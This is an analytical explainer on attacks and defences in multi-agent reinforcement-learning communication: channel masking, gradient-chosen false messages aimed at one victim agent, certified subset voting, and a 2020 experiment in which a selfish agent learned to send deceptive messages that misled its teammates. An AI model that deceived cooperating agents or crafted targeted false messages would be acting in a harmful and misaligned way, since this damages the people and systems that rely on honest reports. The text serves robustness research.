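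To use invented numbers, the team might earn 10 in a single step with every channel open, 4 with five well-chosen channels masked, and 3 with all 36 masked. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.1, and ignoring ξ, the adversary's reward is 0.10, 0.22 and 0.15 respectively, so it learns to mask those five channels.

There are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, ways to mask 36 channels. Ma and colleagues avoid searching through them by combining the decision-makers' separate value estimates with non-negative weights. Raising one estimate then never lowers the total, so each decision-maker can pick its own best action.

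### What retraining changed

The communication policy then trains again while the adversary masks channels. This blocks messages on the channels the agents relied on most, so they have to find other ways to share information.

This spread the traffic more evenly. In StarCraft, the frequency of T2MAC's busiest channel fell from 47.3 to 42.5, and that of its quietest channel rose from 8.2 to 15.2. The standard deviation across channels fell from 14.0 to 9.0, while average traffic hardly changed. I2C changed similarly. In Predator-Prey, traffic also became more even under both policies, but average traffic rose by about 9 per cent.

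Ma and colleagues tested the retrained teams with false messages, using the random and learned attacks described for T2MAC. The table shows the percentage of tasks that I2C teams completed before and after retraining with DMAC.

| Task (team size) | No attack | Random attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft (9) | 76.9 → 79.4 | 27.4 → 66.4 | 22.4 → 58.3 |
| Navigation (7) | 80.1 → 83.6 | 30.8 → 68.2 | 24.3 → 59.9 |
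| Traffic (10) | 85.2 → 90.4 | 38.2 → 70.1 | 37.7 → 67.3 |
| Predator-Prey (8) | 82.4 → 88.1 | 35.7 → 71.9 | 32.5 → 62.5 |

Retraining recovered 60 to 66 per cent of what I2C had lost to the learned attack and 68 to 79 per cent of what it had lost to the random one. T2MAC recovered to a similar extent from the learned attack, and after retraining it completed 69.9 to 74.4 per cent of tasks under the random attack. Both policies also improved by 2 to 6 points without an attack, although some of that gain may come from the extra training itself.

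AME, the defence by Sun and colleagues, raised I2C's results under the learned attack only to between 33.9 and 43.6 per cent. The comparison may be unfair to AME if the attack altered half or more of a victim's messages, because AME was designed for attacks that alter fewer than half.

Ma and colleagues call the learned attack adaptive, but they also say the retrained StarCraft team faces "the same attack" as before. A new attacker trained against the DMAC team might do more damage.

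### Why practice with missing messages helped against false ones

DMAC trains agents to handle only masked messages, not false ones. A receiver can recognise the gap left by a masked message and fall back on other information, but a false message looks like any other, so the receiver has no signal that it should do so.

The retrained teams probably coped better with false messages because they relied less on any one channel. If agent 5 used to act mainly on agent 1's messages and now also uses reports from agents 2 and 6, a false message from agent 1 has less influence. This protection would weaken as the attacker gained control of more channels and would disappear if all the reports were false.

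Spreading traffic also lets previously quiet team members reach more of their teammates. An attacker who can choose which channel to corrupt now gains less, because the busiest channel matters less. But an attacker who gets a random channel controls about as much traffic as before retraining in StarCraft, and slightly more in Predator-Prey.

DMAC also requires alternative channels. In a HAMMER team, every message passes through the hub, so masking an agent's link to it leaves the agent with no other route. Retraining could teach that agent to act without messages, but a team that depends on communication would need a second hub or direct links between agents.

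## One receiver and many senders: a targeted attack and a provable defence

In many-to-one messaging, the receiver can be a hub that passes messages on, or it can act on them itself, as when agent 9 controls a machine using reports from agents 1 to 8. Each agent in a nine-agent broadcast team also has to choose an action based on eight incoming messages. An attacker can therefore target one agent by altering only the messages it receives. This single-victim attack at first affects only that agent, and can reach others only through what the victim does or sends next.

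### Choosing the message, the victim and the moment

In 2026, Standen and colleagues studied which message, agent and time step an attacker should target. Earlier attackers had mostly picked messages arbitrarily or faced teams so small that there was only one message to alter. The attacker in this study knows the agents' networks, and in the experiments it could move a message a distance of at most 1 from the original.

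It makes all three choices with gradients. A gradient measures how quickly one quantity changes in response to a small change in another. Let L be a number that rises as the victim gets closer to an action the attacker wants. The attacker then scores the message from agent j by

P(j) = the sum of |∂L/∂x| over every number x in the message

Suppose agent 9 receives messages of two numbers each. L changes at rates of 0.2 and −0.1 for the numbers in agent 1's message, and at 0.9 and −0.6 for those in agent 4's. The scores are 0.3 and 1.5, so agent 4's message is the better target. The scores ignore the minus signs because the attacker can lower a number as easily as raise it.

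The attacker repeats the calculation for every agent, adds up the scores of each agent's highest-scoring messages and picks the agent with the largest total as its victim. It waits to attack until that total passes a threshold. Since a gradient is reliable only for small changes, the attacker builds the false message in 20 small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one.

### Changing an action and harming the team

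The agents in these tests estimate each action's value, the total future reward they expect after taking it. Suppose agent 9 has three actions, with values of 10, 9.8 and 2. The usual attack is designed to make an agent take any action other than its preferred one, so success may reduce the team's reward by only 0.2. Standen and colleagues tried two other goals. The first is to make the agent take the worst action, which would reduce the reward by 8 but is probably harder to achieve. The second is a compromise that pushes the agent towards each action in proportion to how much worse it looks than the preferred one, which here puts about 98 per cent of the weight on the worst action.

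The goal also affects when the attacker intervenes, which probably mattered most in the traffic task. A car there can only stop or go, so all three goals push it towards the same alternative. But under the usual goal, the gradient contains a factor equal to the probability that a softmax over the action values assigns to the worse action. If the value of stopping is only 0.02 higher than that of going, this factor is about 0.5. If going would cause a collision, with a penalty of 10, it is about 0.00005. The usual goal therefore steers the attacker towards moments when the choice hardly matters. When the attacker aims for the worst action, the factor is about 0.5 in the harmless case and almost 1 in the dangerous one.

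The traffic results fit this explanation. On the four-junction map, attacking in about a quarter of time steps with the usual goal lowered the reward only from −28.2 to −31.1, while attacking with the weighted goal lowered it to −169.8. Choosing messages at random instead of by gradient made little difference (−164.2).

### Results over thirty scenarios

Standen and colleagues tested combinations of five tasks, two communication methods and three attack rates. The attacks occurred on roughly a quarter, half or three-quarters of time steps. In three of the tasks, a navigation game and two versions of Predator-Prey, there were three agents. In the other two, up to 5 or up to 20 cars crossed junctions. The agents either shared their full observations or used RIAL with four possible messages. For comparison, the researchers adapted six rules from attacks on single agents. These rules use the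 agents' action values to choose the victim and when to attack, and the attacker then alters randomly chosen messages with the usual goal.

The table gives the average reward per episode for teams that shared observations, at the highest attack rate. Lower numbers mean more damage.

| Task | No attack | Gradient attack, worst action | Gradient attack, weighted | Most damaging older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
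| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Predator-Prey, four directions | 42.4 | 31.4 | 31.5 | 32.7 |
| Predator-Prey, diagonal moves too | 35.6 | 19.4 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| Traffic, one junction | −1.33 | −18.3 | −18.1 | −16.6 |
| Traffic, four junctions | −28.2 | −177.6 | −190.4 | −261.1 |

The last column gives the older rules an advantage, because it picks the best of them for each task after the results are known. Even so, the gradient attacks do slightly more damage in the first four rows, though clearly less in the fifth. There, a rule that attacks when the gap between the best and worst actions is largest caused 22 collisions per episode, compared with about 15 for the weighted gradient attack. Both gradient attacks did more damage on that map at the middle attack rate than at the highest.

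In a short version of the study, Standen and colleagues report that the gradient attack did best in half of the thirty scenarios, where it improved on the older rules by a mean of 42 per cent. Choosing messages by gradient was about as good as or better than choosing them at random in 29 scenarios, but in many of these the two were nearly equal. The gain was clearest in Predator-Prey with diagonal moves, where choosing by gradient lowered the team's reward under the weighted attack from 20.8 to 17.1. In the same task, the number of changed actions was again a poor guide to the harm done. One older rule changed 99 per cent of the victim's actions and left the team with a reward of 24.0, while the weighted attack changed 91 per cent and left it with 17.1.

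Some attacks helped the team. In navigation with shared observations, most of the attacks at the lowest rate raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2. Standen and colleagues conclude that the agents were not as well trained as the attack method assumes. The attacker relies on the victim's estimates of which actions are bad, and if those are wrong, it may push the victim into a better action.

RIAL teams were much harder to harm. On the four-junction map, the gradient attacks changed at most 2 per cent of the victim's actions and lowered the reward from −25.8 to −27.1 at worst. In Predator-Prey with diagonal moves, the worst-action attack lowered the reward from 35.5 to 29.7 at the highest rate, but the team caught as many prey as before. Standen and colleagues attribute such losses to delay, but the reward formula suggests that the loss in this task came from failed attempts to catch prey.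 Each catch adds 10 to the reward and each agent's failed attempt subtracts 0.5, so with catches unchanged, failed attempts must have risen from about 10 to about 22 per episode.

The limit on the size of changes may explain much of RIAL's advantage. Its messages are pairs of numbers, each 1 or −1, so the closest two valid messages are a distance of 2 apart, and a change of at most 1 can move a message at most halfway to another valid one. Standen and colleagues point out that a receiver could undo small changes by rounding each message to the nearest valid one. The attacker could then only replace whole messages. An attacker allowed to do that might have harmed the RIAL teams far more.

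### Deciding many times from a few messages

The Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, defends an agent against an attacker that can make any change to fewer than half of the messages the agent receives. The agent works out which action it would take based on each of many small subsets of its messages, then combines these actions. Unlike learned filters, AME does not need to identify the false messages.

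The agents train with honest messages only. At each step, every agent receives a random subset of k messages and learns to act on those and its own history. After deployment, it runs the same trained network on every subset of size k. If it chooses from a list of actions, such as eight directions of movement, it takes the action that the network outputs for most subsets. If its action is a continuous quantity, such as acceleration, it takes the median output for each component.

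For example, suppose agent 9 has learned to set its speed to the average of whatever messages it is given, and receives the numbers from the CommNet example: 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 from honest senders and 805 from agent 1. Averaging all eight would give 105. If agent 9 instead averages each of the 28 possible pairs, the 21 pairs without agent 1 give speeds between 4 and 6, and the seven with it give speeds above 400. The median of all 28 speeds is 5.25, compared with 5 if agent 1 had sent 5.

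### When clean subsets form a majority

A subset is clean if it contains no false message. Let M be the number of incoming messages and C the number of false ones. There are "M choose k" subsets of size k, which is M!/(k!(M − k)!), and "M − C choose k" of them are clean. Clean subsets therefore form a majority when

(M − C choose k) > ½ (M choose k)

The same condition can be written more conveniently by drawing the messages one at a time. The first is honest with probability (M − C)/M, the second is honest with probability (M − C − 1)/(M − 1) given that the first was, and so on for k draws. The product of these probabilities must exceed ½. For pairs drawn from eight messages, two of them false, the product is 6/8 × 5/7 = 15/28, just above ½.

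The next table extends the speed example to more false senders. Each additional one replaces an honest 5 with 805.

| False messages | Clean pairs (of 28) | Plain average | Median over pairs | Median over single messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 105 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 205 | 5.75 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 305 | 404.5 | 6 |

With three false messages, only 10 of the 28 pairs are clean, so the defence fails. Agent 9 can still defend itself by using one message at a time, since five of the eight are honest. Subsets of one always satisfy the condition when fewer than half the messages are false. If agent 9 expects only one false message, it can use subsets of three, because 35 of the 56 are clean. Subsets of four would leave exactly half clean, which is not a majority.

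The subsets can keep growing with the team only if the attacker controls a shrinking share of the senders. If a quarter of the messages are false, for example, the largest subsets that work are pairs, whether there are 8 messages or 100.

The proof for continuous actions rests on a simple property of the median. If more than half of a list of numbers come from clean subsets, the false ones cannot fill either the lower or the upper half of the list. The median therefore lies between the smallest and largest clean recommendations, however extreme the others are. (Trimmed averages, which discard the most extreme values, use similar reasoning.)

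### Why votes need more agreement

In a vote among discrete actions, a harmful action can win even when most pairs of messages are clean. Suppose two of eight messages are false, so that 15 of the 28 pairs are clean and 13 contain at least one false message. If the clean pairs split 8 to 7 between two sensible actions and the other 13 all recommend a harmful one, the harmful action wins.

Sun and colleagues therefore require the winning action to get more votes than there are subsets containing a false message, so that at least one clean subset must have voted for it. With pairs, one false message appears in 7 subsets, so the winner needs 8 votes. With two false messages, 13 pairs contain at least one of them, so the winner needs 14 votes. If all 13 of those pairs vote for something else, 14 of the 15 clean pairs must agree. With single messages, the winner needs 2 votes if one message is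 false, 3 if two are, and 4 if three are.

This is a worst-case requirement, since a pair with one honest and one false message may still yield a vote for a good action. If the receiver knows how many false messages to allow for, it can check whether the guarantee holds at each step by counting the votes.

AME would probably make some of the gradient attack's choices less useful. Each message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, so it can sway at most a quarter of the votes. The attacker could still gain by waiting until the honest messages disagree, because the vote count falls short then.

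### What the certificate covers

When its conditions hold, AME's guarantee covers any change to up to C messages at every step. In a vote, the agent takes an action that at least one clean subset recommends. With a median, each component of the action lies within the range that clean subsets recommend. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car whose clean subsets recommend 40 and 50 miles per hour, for which 45 should also be safe. But a value in between is not always safe. If some clean subsets recommend steering left around an obstacle and others recommend steering right, the median may send the car straight towards it.

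The guarantee also covers long-run reward. When the agent chooses actions by vote, it collects at least as much reward under attack as the trained policy would in its worst possible episode with honest messages, because each action it takes could have come from a subset of only honest messages. This holds only if the chosen action gets enough votes at every step, and the worst possible episode may be much worse than a typical one.

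For continuous actions, the expected future reward under attack is at least

V − (ε + γ Vₘₐₓ η)/(1 − γ)

where V is what the trained policy would expect with honest messages, Vₘₐₓ is the largest size that any policy's expected reward can have, and γ is the discount factor. The other two terms compare actions within the clean range: ε is the largest difference they can make to the immediate reward, and η the largest difference they can make to the probabilities of what happens next.

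This bound can be too loose to be useful. If movement is deterministic, two slightly different accelerations lead to two different positions, and η takes its maximum value of 2 even if the positions are only a millimetre apart. For any γ above ½, the reward guaranteed by the formula is then lower than the lowest possible reward. The guarantee on the immediate action still holds and is more informative in such cases.

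The reward proofs consider one agent at a time and assume its teammates' policies are fixed. They also count false messages when they reach the receiver. If CommNet's agents exchange two rounds of messages before acting, each second-round message from an honest agent may already contain some of agent 1's false content. All eight messages could then count as altered, far more than AME allows.

### Why honest messages must overlap

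AME assumes that several honest senders know enough to recommend similar actions. If only agent 1 has seen the prey, its message appears in 7 of agent 9's 28 pairs, and the other 21 can outvote it, just as they would a lone false report. Agent 9 then ignores the only useful message it received, although the certificate still holds because a clean subset did recommend the chosen action.

This is why AME, the defence that voted over subsets of messages, did badly in the tests by Yu and colleagues even without an attack. AME also assumes a limit on how many messages are false at once, and the attacks in those tests had no such limit. If each message is false with probability 0.3, an agent with four incoming messages gets two or more false ones in about 35 per cent of steps.

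Small subsets lose information even when messages overlap, because the network receives only k messages at a time. Sun and colleagues found that larger subsets raised the reward without an attack and lowered it under attack. They recommend the largest subset size that still leaves most subsets clean. If k equals the number of incoming messages, there is only one subset and AME offers no protection.

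### The 2022 experiments

Sun and colleagues tested AME on three tasks, using pairs of messages in the main comparisons. With pairs, the guarantee covers two false messages when an agent has eight or nine senders, but the researchers also tested attacks with three.

In the first task, nine agents searched for food of their own colour while avoiding poison. An agent that saw a teammate's food sent that teammate the location, and each receiver kept the latest message from every teammate, so reports accumulated. In the second, ten distributors stocked three products for 300 buyers and told one another what their own customers had ordered. Their messages overlapped almost ideally because all ten sampled the same demand. In the third, nine agents each saw small patches of a handwritten digit and exchanged learned messages to identify it.

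The attackers used both simple and learned methods. A simple attacker in the food task filled its messages with 1s and −1s chosen at random, and one in the stock task reported the most popular products as the least popular. The learned attacker trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's reward. This training may not find the most damaging messages, although Sun and colleagues regard the learned attacker as a worst case.

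Undefended agents lost much of their reward, and under the learned attack they sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. With one or two false messages, AME agents did about as well as without an attack. With three false messages, where the guarantee no longer applies, they still did better than the undefended agents.

Alternately training the agents and the attackers against each other protected the agents no better than having no defence. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agents could not adapt because the changes to messages were large and could come from any of many senders. MA3C, which had more success with this approach, limited the size of each change.

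AME also did well in the digit task when six of the eight incoming messages were random, even though only one of the 28 pairs was clean. Random messages rarely lead to the same wrong answer, so their effects don't combine. Attackers who coordinated their messages would be a much harder test.

A later approach to certification drops the limit on how many messages an attacker can alter. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) argues that this limit is unsuited to complex settings and introduces CroMAC. CroMAC later failed completely in Hallway under the one-step attack by Song and colleagues. In Ma and colleagues' 2025 tests, AME recovered only part of the performance the teams had lost.

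### The cost of checking subsets

Training takes no more computation with AME than without it, because the agents still learn a single network. When acting with pairs of messages, however, each agent in a team of nine runs its network 28 times per step, or 252 runs for the whole team. That is manageable for small networks, but the number grows quickly with larger subsets. In a team of thirty with three false messages, the largest safe subset has five messages, and there are 118,755 subsets of that size.

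Sun and colleagues also describe a way to find suspicious senders by comparing the action the receiver would choose from each message alone with the median of those actions. In a test with six honest senders and two compromised ones, the compromised senders' messages stood out. In the team of thirty, removing one false message would increase the largest safe subset from five messages to eight, so each decision could use more information. But the receiver would then have about 3.1 million subsets to check.

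An agent can save work by checking only a random sample of subsets, but this weakens the guarantee. The table shows the probability that most of the sampled pairs contain no false messages when two of eight messages are false.

| Pairs checked | Probability of a clean majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 9 | 60% |
| 21 | 74% |
| 25 | 86% |
| 28 | 100% |

Only 15 of the 28 pairs are clean, so skipping even a few weakens the guarantee considerably. An episode in the food task lasts up to 200 steps, and an agent that checks 25 pairs at each step is almost certain to draw a sample without a clean majority at some point. Sun and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier defence for images, whose guarantee holds only with some probability at each decision and weakens over a sequence of decisions. In practice, sampling did better than these figures suggest. Even agents that used a single random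 pair in the food task earned much more under attack than undefended ones, probably because they avoided the false messages about half the time.

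## Neighbourhood aggregation: a self-interested agent that learns to mislead

In a 2020 experiment on a team whose agents heard only their neighbours, one agent learned to mislead the others because doing so earned it more reward, without being trained to attack the team. This happened even though an agent could receive a false message directly only from a neighbour, a restriction that makes neighbourhood aggregation look safer than broadcast.

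### How a graph carries messages

Many systems of this kind use a graph neural network, which treats agents as points and their communication links as lines between them. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) link two agents whenever they are closer than a set distance, so the graph changes as the agents move. In the adjacency matrix S, the entry for agents i and j is 1 if they are linked and 0 otherwise.

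Put the outgoing messages in a table X with one row per agent. Multiplying S by X gives a new table, in which row i is the sum of the messages from agent i's neighbours. Multiplying by S again makes each agent add up the sums that its neighbours have just computed. Each multiplication is one round and carries information one hop further. The full calculation is

X′ = σ(Σₖ Sᵏ X Hₖ), with k running from 0 to K

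where the learned matrix Hₖ determines how an agent uses what arrives over k hops, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. Row i of X′ goes into the network that chooses agent i's action. Each agent can work out its own row from what its neighbours send, so the team needs no hub.

### How K and the graph limit reach

Each entry of Sᵏ counts the walks of exactly k links between two agents, including walks that double back. For agent 1, in the corner of the three-by-three grid, the counts are:

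| Links in the walk (k) | To agent 1 | To agents 2 and 4 (each) | To agents 3 and 7 (each) | To agent 5 | To agents 6 and 8 (each) | To agent 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 6 |

If two agents are more than K links apart, the entry for that pair is zero in every power of S up to K. A false message from one, however extreme, has no effect on the other in that time step. With K = 2, agent 1 can reach five agents but cannot affect agents 6, 8 and 9. Blumenkamp and Prorok also allow for stacking L of these calculations, which raises the limit to L × K links.

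Distance protects agents within K hops much less. If each agent averages the messages it receives instead of summing them, agent 1's message has a weight of 1/6 in agent 5's two-hop average and 1/9 in agent 9's four-hop average, only slightly below the 1/8 it would have in a plain broadcast average. The learned matrices can also amplify or shrink what arrives over any number of hops.

### Three tasks and one selfish agent

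Blumenkamp and Prorok used three tasks on grids with obstacles. In the coverage task, six agents explore a 24-by-24 map on which 40 per cent of the cells are blocked. An agent earns 1 point each time it enters a cell that no agent has visited. In split coverage, a wall with a one-cell gap divides the map. All six agents start in the left half, but only cells in the right half earn points. In path planning, 16 agents cross a 12-by-12 warehouse to their assigned goals, and each earns 1 point for every time step it spends at its goal, up to 50. Two agents cannot occupy the same cell, and an agent does not know where the others are unless they communicate.

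The agents first trained as a cooperative team. They shared one set of network weights, and training reinforced actions that raised any agent's reward. The researchers then replaced one agent with a selfish one, which learned to maximise only its own reward while the other agents' networks stayed fixed. This took longer than training the team. In the coverage task, for example, the team trained for 20 million time steps and the selfish agent for 40 million.

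The rule for training the selfish agent, n, explains how self-interest can turn into deception. It adjusts the agent's network in the direction

gₙ = E[Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) Aₙ]

where πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ given everyone's observations z, and Aₙ measures how much better the selfish agent did than expected. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the selfish agent's own network that would most increase log πⱼ. The sum includes all the agents. If a teammate turns left and the selfish agent then does unusually well, training changes the selfish agent's network to make that teammate more likely to turn left. The teammate's network is fixed, so the only way to do this within a time step is through messages.

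The rule gives the selfish agent direct credit for changing what others do, though it doesn't mention lying. Calculating the adjustment also requires tracing each message's effect through the teammates' networks, whereas the attacker that Xue and colleagues later built had to discover useful messages by trial and error. The experiment therefore shows that self-interest is enough to produce deception when the learner has both this direct credit and access to its teammates' networks. A selfish agent without that access might find deception much harder to learn.

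### What the selfish agent gained and the others lost

The table gives the average return per agent over 100 episodes, with standard deviations. In the "silent" column, the selfish agent could not send messages to the others.

| Task (team size) | Agents | All cooperative, no messages | All cooperative, with messages | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sends messages | After the others retrain |
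|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (6) | Cooperative | 63.2 ± 5.9 | 67.1 ± 2.8 | 58.6 ± 2.3 | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 60.8 ± 2.7 |
| | Selfish | – | – | 45.5 ± 10.0 | 103.7 ± 21.1 | 32.9 ± 13.3 |
| Split coverage (6) | Cooperative | 38.9 ± 11.0 | 52.9 ± 0.5 | 47.5 ± 1.9 | 34.8 ± 3.0 | 50.8 ± 1.4 |
| | Selfish | – | – | 27.6 ± 9.4 | 90.9 ± 15.0 | 10.4 ± 6.8 |
| Path planning (16) | Cooperative | 22.4 ± 6.6 | 29.1 ± 6.0 | 28.0 ± 6.6 | 8.9 ± 4.3 | 27.1 ± 5.0 |
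| | Selfish | – | – | 17.8 ± 19.8 | 37.7 ± 10.1 | 5.6 ± 13.8 |

Being able to send messages raised the selfish agent's return by 128 per cent in coverage, 229 per cent in split coverage and 112 per cent in path planning. In coverage, the cooperative agents' average fell from 67.1 to 45.6 after the selfish agent arrived.

That fall is probably overstated. Six agents averaging 67.1 cells would have covered 403 cells, but the map has only about 346 free ones. The split-coverage figure has the same problem. The totals make sense if the all-cooperative averages were calculated by dividing the team's points by five instead of six, which would make the true starting average in coverage about 56. The run with a silent selfish agent is a better baseline in any case, because the two runs differ mainly in whether the selfish agent can send messages. On that comparison, its messages lowered the cooperative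 agents' average score by 13.0 points in coverage, 12.7 in split coverage and 19.1 in path planning.

In the two coverage tasks, the messages mostly moved points from one agent to another. In split coverage, the five cooperative agents together lost 63.5 points and the selfish agent gained 63.3. Each run was long enough for a single agent to visit every rewarded cell, so nearly all those cells were eventually covered, whichever agents visited them. The team probably took longer to cover them, though, because one misleading agent greatly slowed coverage in later tests by Mitchell and colleagues on the same kind of map.

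The team as a whole fared much worse in path planning. The selfish agent gained 19.9 points while the other fifteen lost about 287 between them, or 14 for each point it gained. This is probably because agents that misjudge where a teammate is going can block one another in the narrow aisles and delay everyone behind them.

The standard deviations describe how much returns varied between episodes, not between separately trained teams. With 100 episodes, the averages are fairly precise for these agents. Another selfish agent, trained from a different starting point, might learn a more or less harmful strategy.

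### Reading the messages

To find out what the selfish agent was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter, a separate network that turns a message back into the observation it encodes. They trained it on 50,000 examples of cooperative agents' observations and messages. In the coverage tasks, it reconstructed a map of the cells the sender had visited, and in path planning, the sender's goal. The researchers then scored how closely each reconstruction matched what the sender had observed, with 1 being a perfect match.

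| Task | Cooperative agents' messages | Selfish agent's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Split coverage | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Path planning | 1.00 | 0.32 |

In path planning, for example, the cooperative agents' messages matched their true goals, while the selfish agent's messages indicated a goal it did not have.

A low score alone does not prove deception, because the selfish agent could have been reporting the truth in a code the interpreter had never learned. But the agent's teammates had trained only on cooperative messages and had not learned a new code either, so the interpreter's reading is a reasonable guide to how they understood the selfish agent's messages.

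A second interpreter gives stronger evidence. It used the combined information each agent had after communicating to reconstruct that agent's picture of which cells the whole team had covered. In the published coverage example, these pictures scored 0.84 when the selfish agent was silent and 0.38 when it sent messages. In split coverage, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.42. The messages therefore gave the cooperative agents a false picture of the map. An agent that believes a region is already covered has no reason to go there, which would leave those cells to the selfish agent.

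### Why deception needed something to compete for

In another test, a wall completely separated the two halves of the map, but messages could still cross it. When the selfish agent shared the right half with the others, its messages again raised its return and lowered theirs. When it had the left half to itself, its messages made no difference to anyone's return.

The training rule explains this result. If the other agents can't reach the selfish agent's cells, their actions don't affect its reward. The terms in the sum that come from their actions then average to zero, so training doesn't consistently favour messages that change those actions. The selfish agent also has no incentive to be accurate. Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that harmful messages emerge when agents draw their rewards from a limited pool or compete for resources, even if the agent sending them wasn't designed as an adversary.

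This means the problem can arise even in teams that nobody has hacked. For example, delivery robots from two companies might share a warehouse and exchange planned routes to avoid collisions. If each company trains its robots only on its own deliveries, a robot could benefit from announcing a false route that clears an aisle for it. A reward shared by the whole team removes this incentive but does not stop an attacker who takes over an agent later.

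### Retraining removed this deceiver's advantage

Finally, the cooperative agents resumed training with the selfish agent in the team. In coverage, their average return rose from 45.6 to 60.8, and the selfish agent's fell from 103.7 to 32.9, below the 45.5 it had earned when silent. It also earned less than when silent in the other two tasks. The cooperative agents had at least learned to discount its messages. They may also have learned to use them, since a sender that lies predictably still reveals information.

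But they had adapted to one deceiver with one learned strategy. Blumenkamp and Prorok left it to future work to train both sides together, so the selfish agent apparently had no chance to respond, and it might well have found new ways to mislead them. When Xue and colleagues let their attacker retrain against a fixed filter, it again did substantial damage. Retraining the team also requires the deceiver to be present while the team is still learning, which would not happen if an agent turned selfish only after deployment.

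Mitchell and colleagues in Prorok's group then developed a Gaussian-process filter that does not need examples of the deceiver's messages. Without the filter, a selfish agent in the coverage task visited 4.3 times as many cells as the average cooperative agent by the end of the run. With the filter, the same agent visited fewer cells than its teammates. A selfish agent trained against the filter still visited more than twice as many cells as its teammates.

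### Why limited range did not prevent the harm

One selfish agent did a great deal of harm even though the agents could communicate only with others in range. Part of the reason may be that a selfish agent has the most to gain from deceiving the agents around it, because it competes mainly with them for cells and aisles, and its messages reach them first. The harm can also spread to teammates that never received the false message, because an agent that wrongly avoids one region will crowd into another and take cells from the agents there.

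It is less clear how much protection a shorter range would give. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not report the communication range or K, or compare different settings. The range may have been long, since agents in the follow-up coverage tests could communicate up to 16 cells away on a map 24 cells wide. Two agents placed at random on that map are within range about 70 per cent of the time, so even single-hop communication is close to broadcast.

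The selfish agent's power was also limited because agents in this protocol forward plain sums. It could falsify its own message, but with a single layer it could not alter the messages it forwarded from its neighbours. A Byzantine agent could do both. In the grid, four of the six shortest routes between agents 1 and 9 pass through agent 5, so a Byzantine agent 5 could distort most of what they learn about each other.

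### Depth in later systems

Later designers have mostly kept their graph networks shallow, which limits how far a false message spreads. The survey by Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues includes six methods that link nearby agents, and five of them use one to three layers. But three layers are enough for a message to reach nearly every agent in a team of nine.

The number of layers does not always equal the number of hops. In methods with several rounds of communication, agents exchange updated messages at each layer, so three layers carry information three hops. MAGEC, a system for robots on patrol, has ten layers but only one round of communication. Each robot builds its own graph from what it has seen and received, then runs all ten layers on it. The extra layers let a false report influence more of the robot's calculations, but they don't carry the report to any robot beyond the sender's range.

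Designers keep networks shallow because deep ones are hard to train. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) points out that a task needs at least r rounds if the relevant information is r hops away, but that standard networks gradually fail at such tasks as r grows. One cause is over-squashing, in which an agent has to compress information from a rapidly growing number of others into a list of fixed length. Another is over-smoothing, in which repeated mixing makes all the agents' internal states nearly the same. Attali, Pernelle and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing*, set out a 2023 theorem that limits how much one point in a graph can influence another. In simplified form, for two points r hops apart, the influence is at most

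C × γ × (a/d)ʳ

where γ is the number of walks of a suitable length between them, d is the smallest number of links that any point has, and C and a depend on the network.

The same limit applies to a false message. When a is smaller than d, the message's influence shrinks quickly with distance, and it shrinks further if few routes connect the two agents. But the limit applies per unit of change in the message, so an attacker can compensate with a more extreme message unless the receivers cap message size. If training produces large weights, a can exceed d, and distance then gives no guaranteed protection within K hops.

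The usual remedy for over-squashing is to add links at the graph's bottlenecks, but this also gives false messages a shorter route. Suppose a designer links agents 1 and 9, at opposite corners of the grid. A message from agent 1 then reaches all eight teammates in two rounds instead of four. Its weight in agent 9's average is 1/3 after one hop, compared with 1/9 after four hops without the link.

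### Graphs built for speed

Some recent systems choose links to spread information quickly. *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges the agents in a circle, and each agent sends messages to those 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead. With nine agents, this takes 36 deliveries per round, half as many as broadcast, and any message can reach the whole team in two rounds.

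The ExpoComm system exchanges messages only once per time step, but each agent's next message depends on its previous one and on those it has received, so information keeps travelling from step to step. In a team of 100, it can reach every agent within seven time steps. If agents have this kind of memory, the K-hop bound therefore limits how far a false message can spread before the next action, but not how far it can spread over an episode.

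Luo and Shao (2026), in *Cayley Graph Optimization for Scalable Multi-Agent Communication Topologies*, use reinforcement learning to search for circular patterns of links that spread information even faster. They compare their graphs with the Moore bound, the number of agents a message could reach in a given number of hops if no two routes led to the same agent. With four links per agent, a message can reach at most 4 others in one hop, 16 in two and 52 in three. Luo and Shao try to get as close as possible to these numbers, which for a security designer are the worst case for how far a message can spread.

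Their graphs also cope better with broken links than earlier designs, because messages can take other routes. False messages can take those routes too, so the extra routes help against an attacker only if the receiver compares what arrives by each one, as *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes for information that agents exchange during training.

### Testing for robustness and cutting links

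Research on graph-based communication has paid little attention to malicious messages. The checklist that Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues use to compare methods covers range, team size, bandwidth, noise and lost messages, but not deliberately false ones. Only two of the eleven methods, MAGEC and HetGPPO, were tested with noisy messages, and only MAGEC was tested with lost ones. Neither kind of test shows much about how a method would handle a sender that has learned which false message will benefit it.

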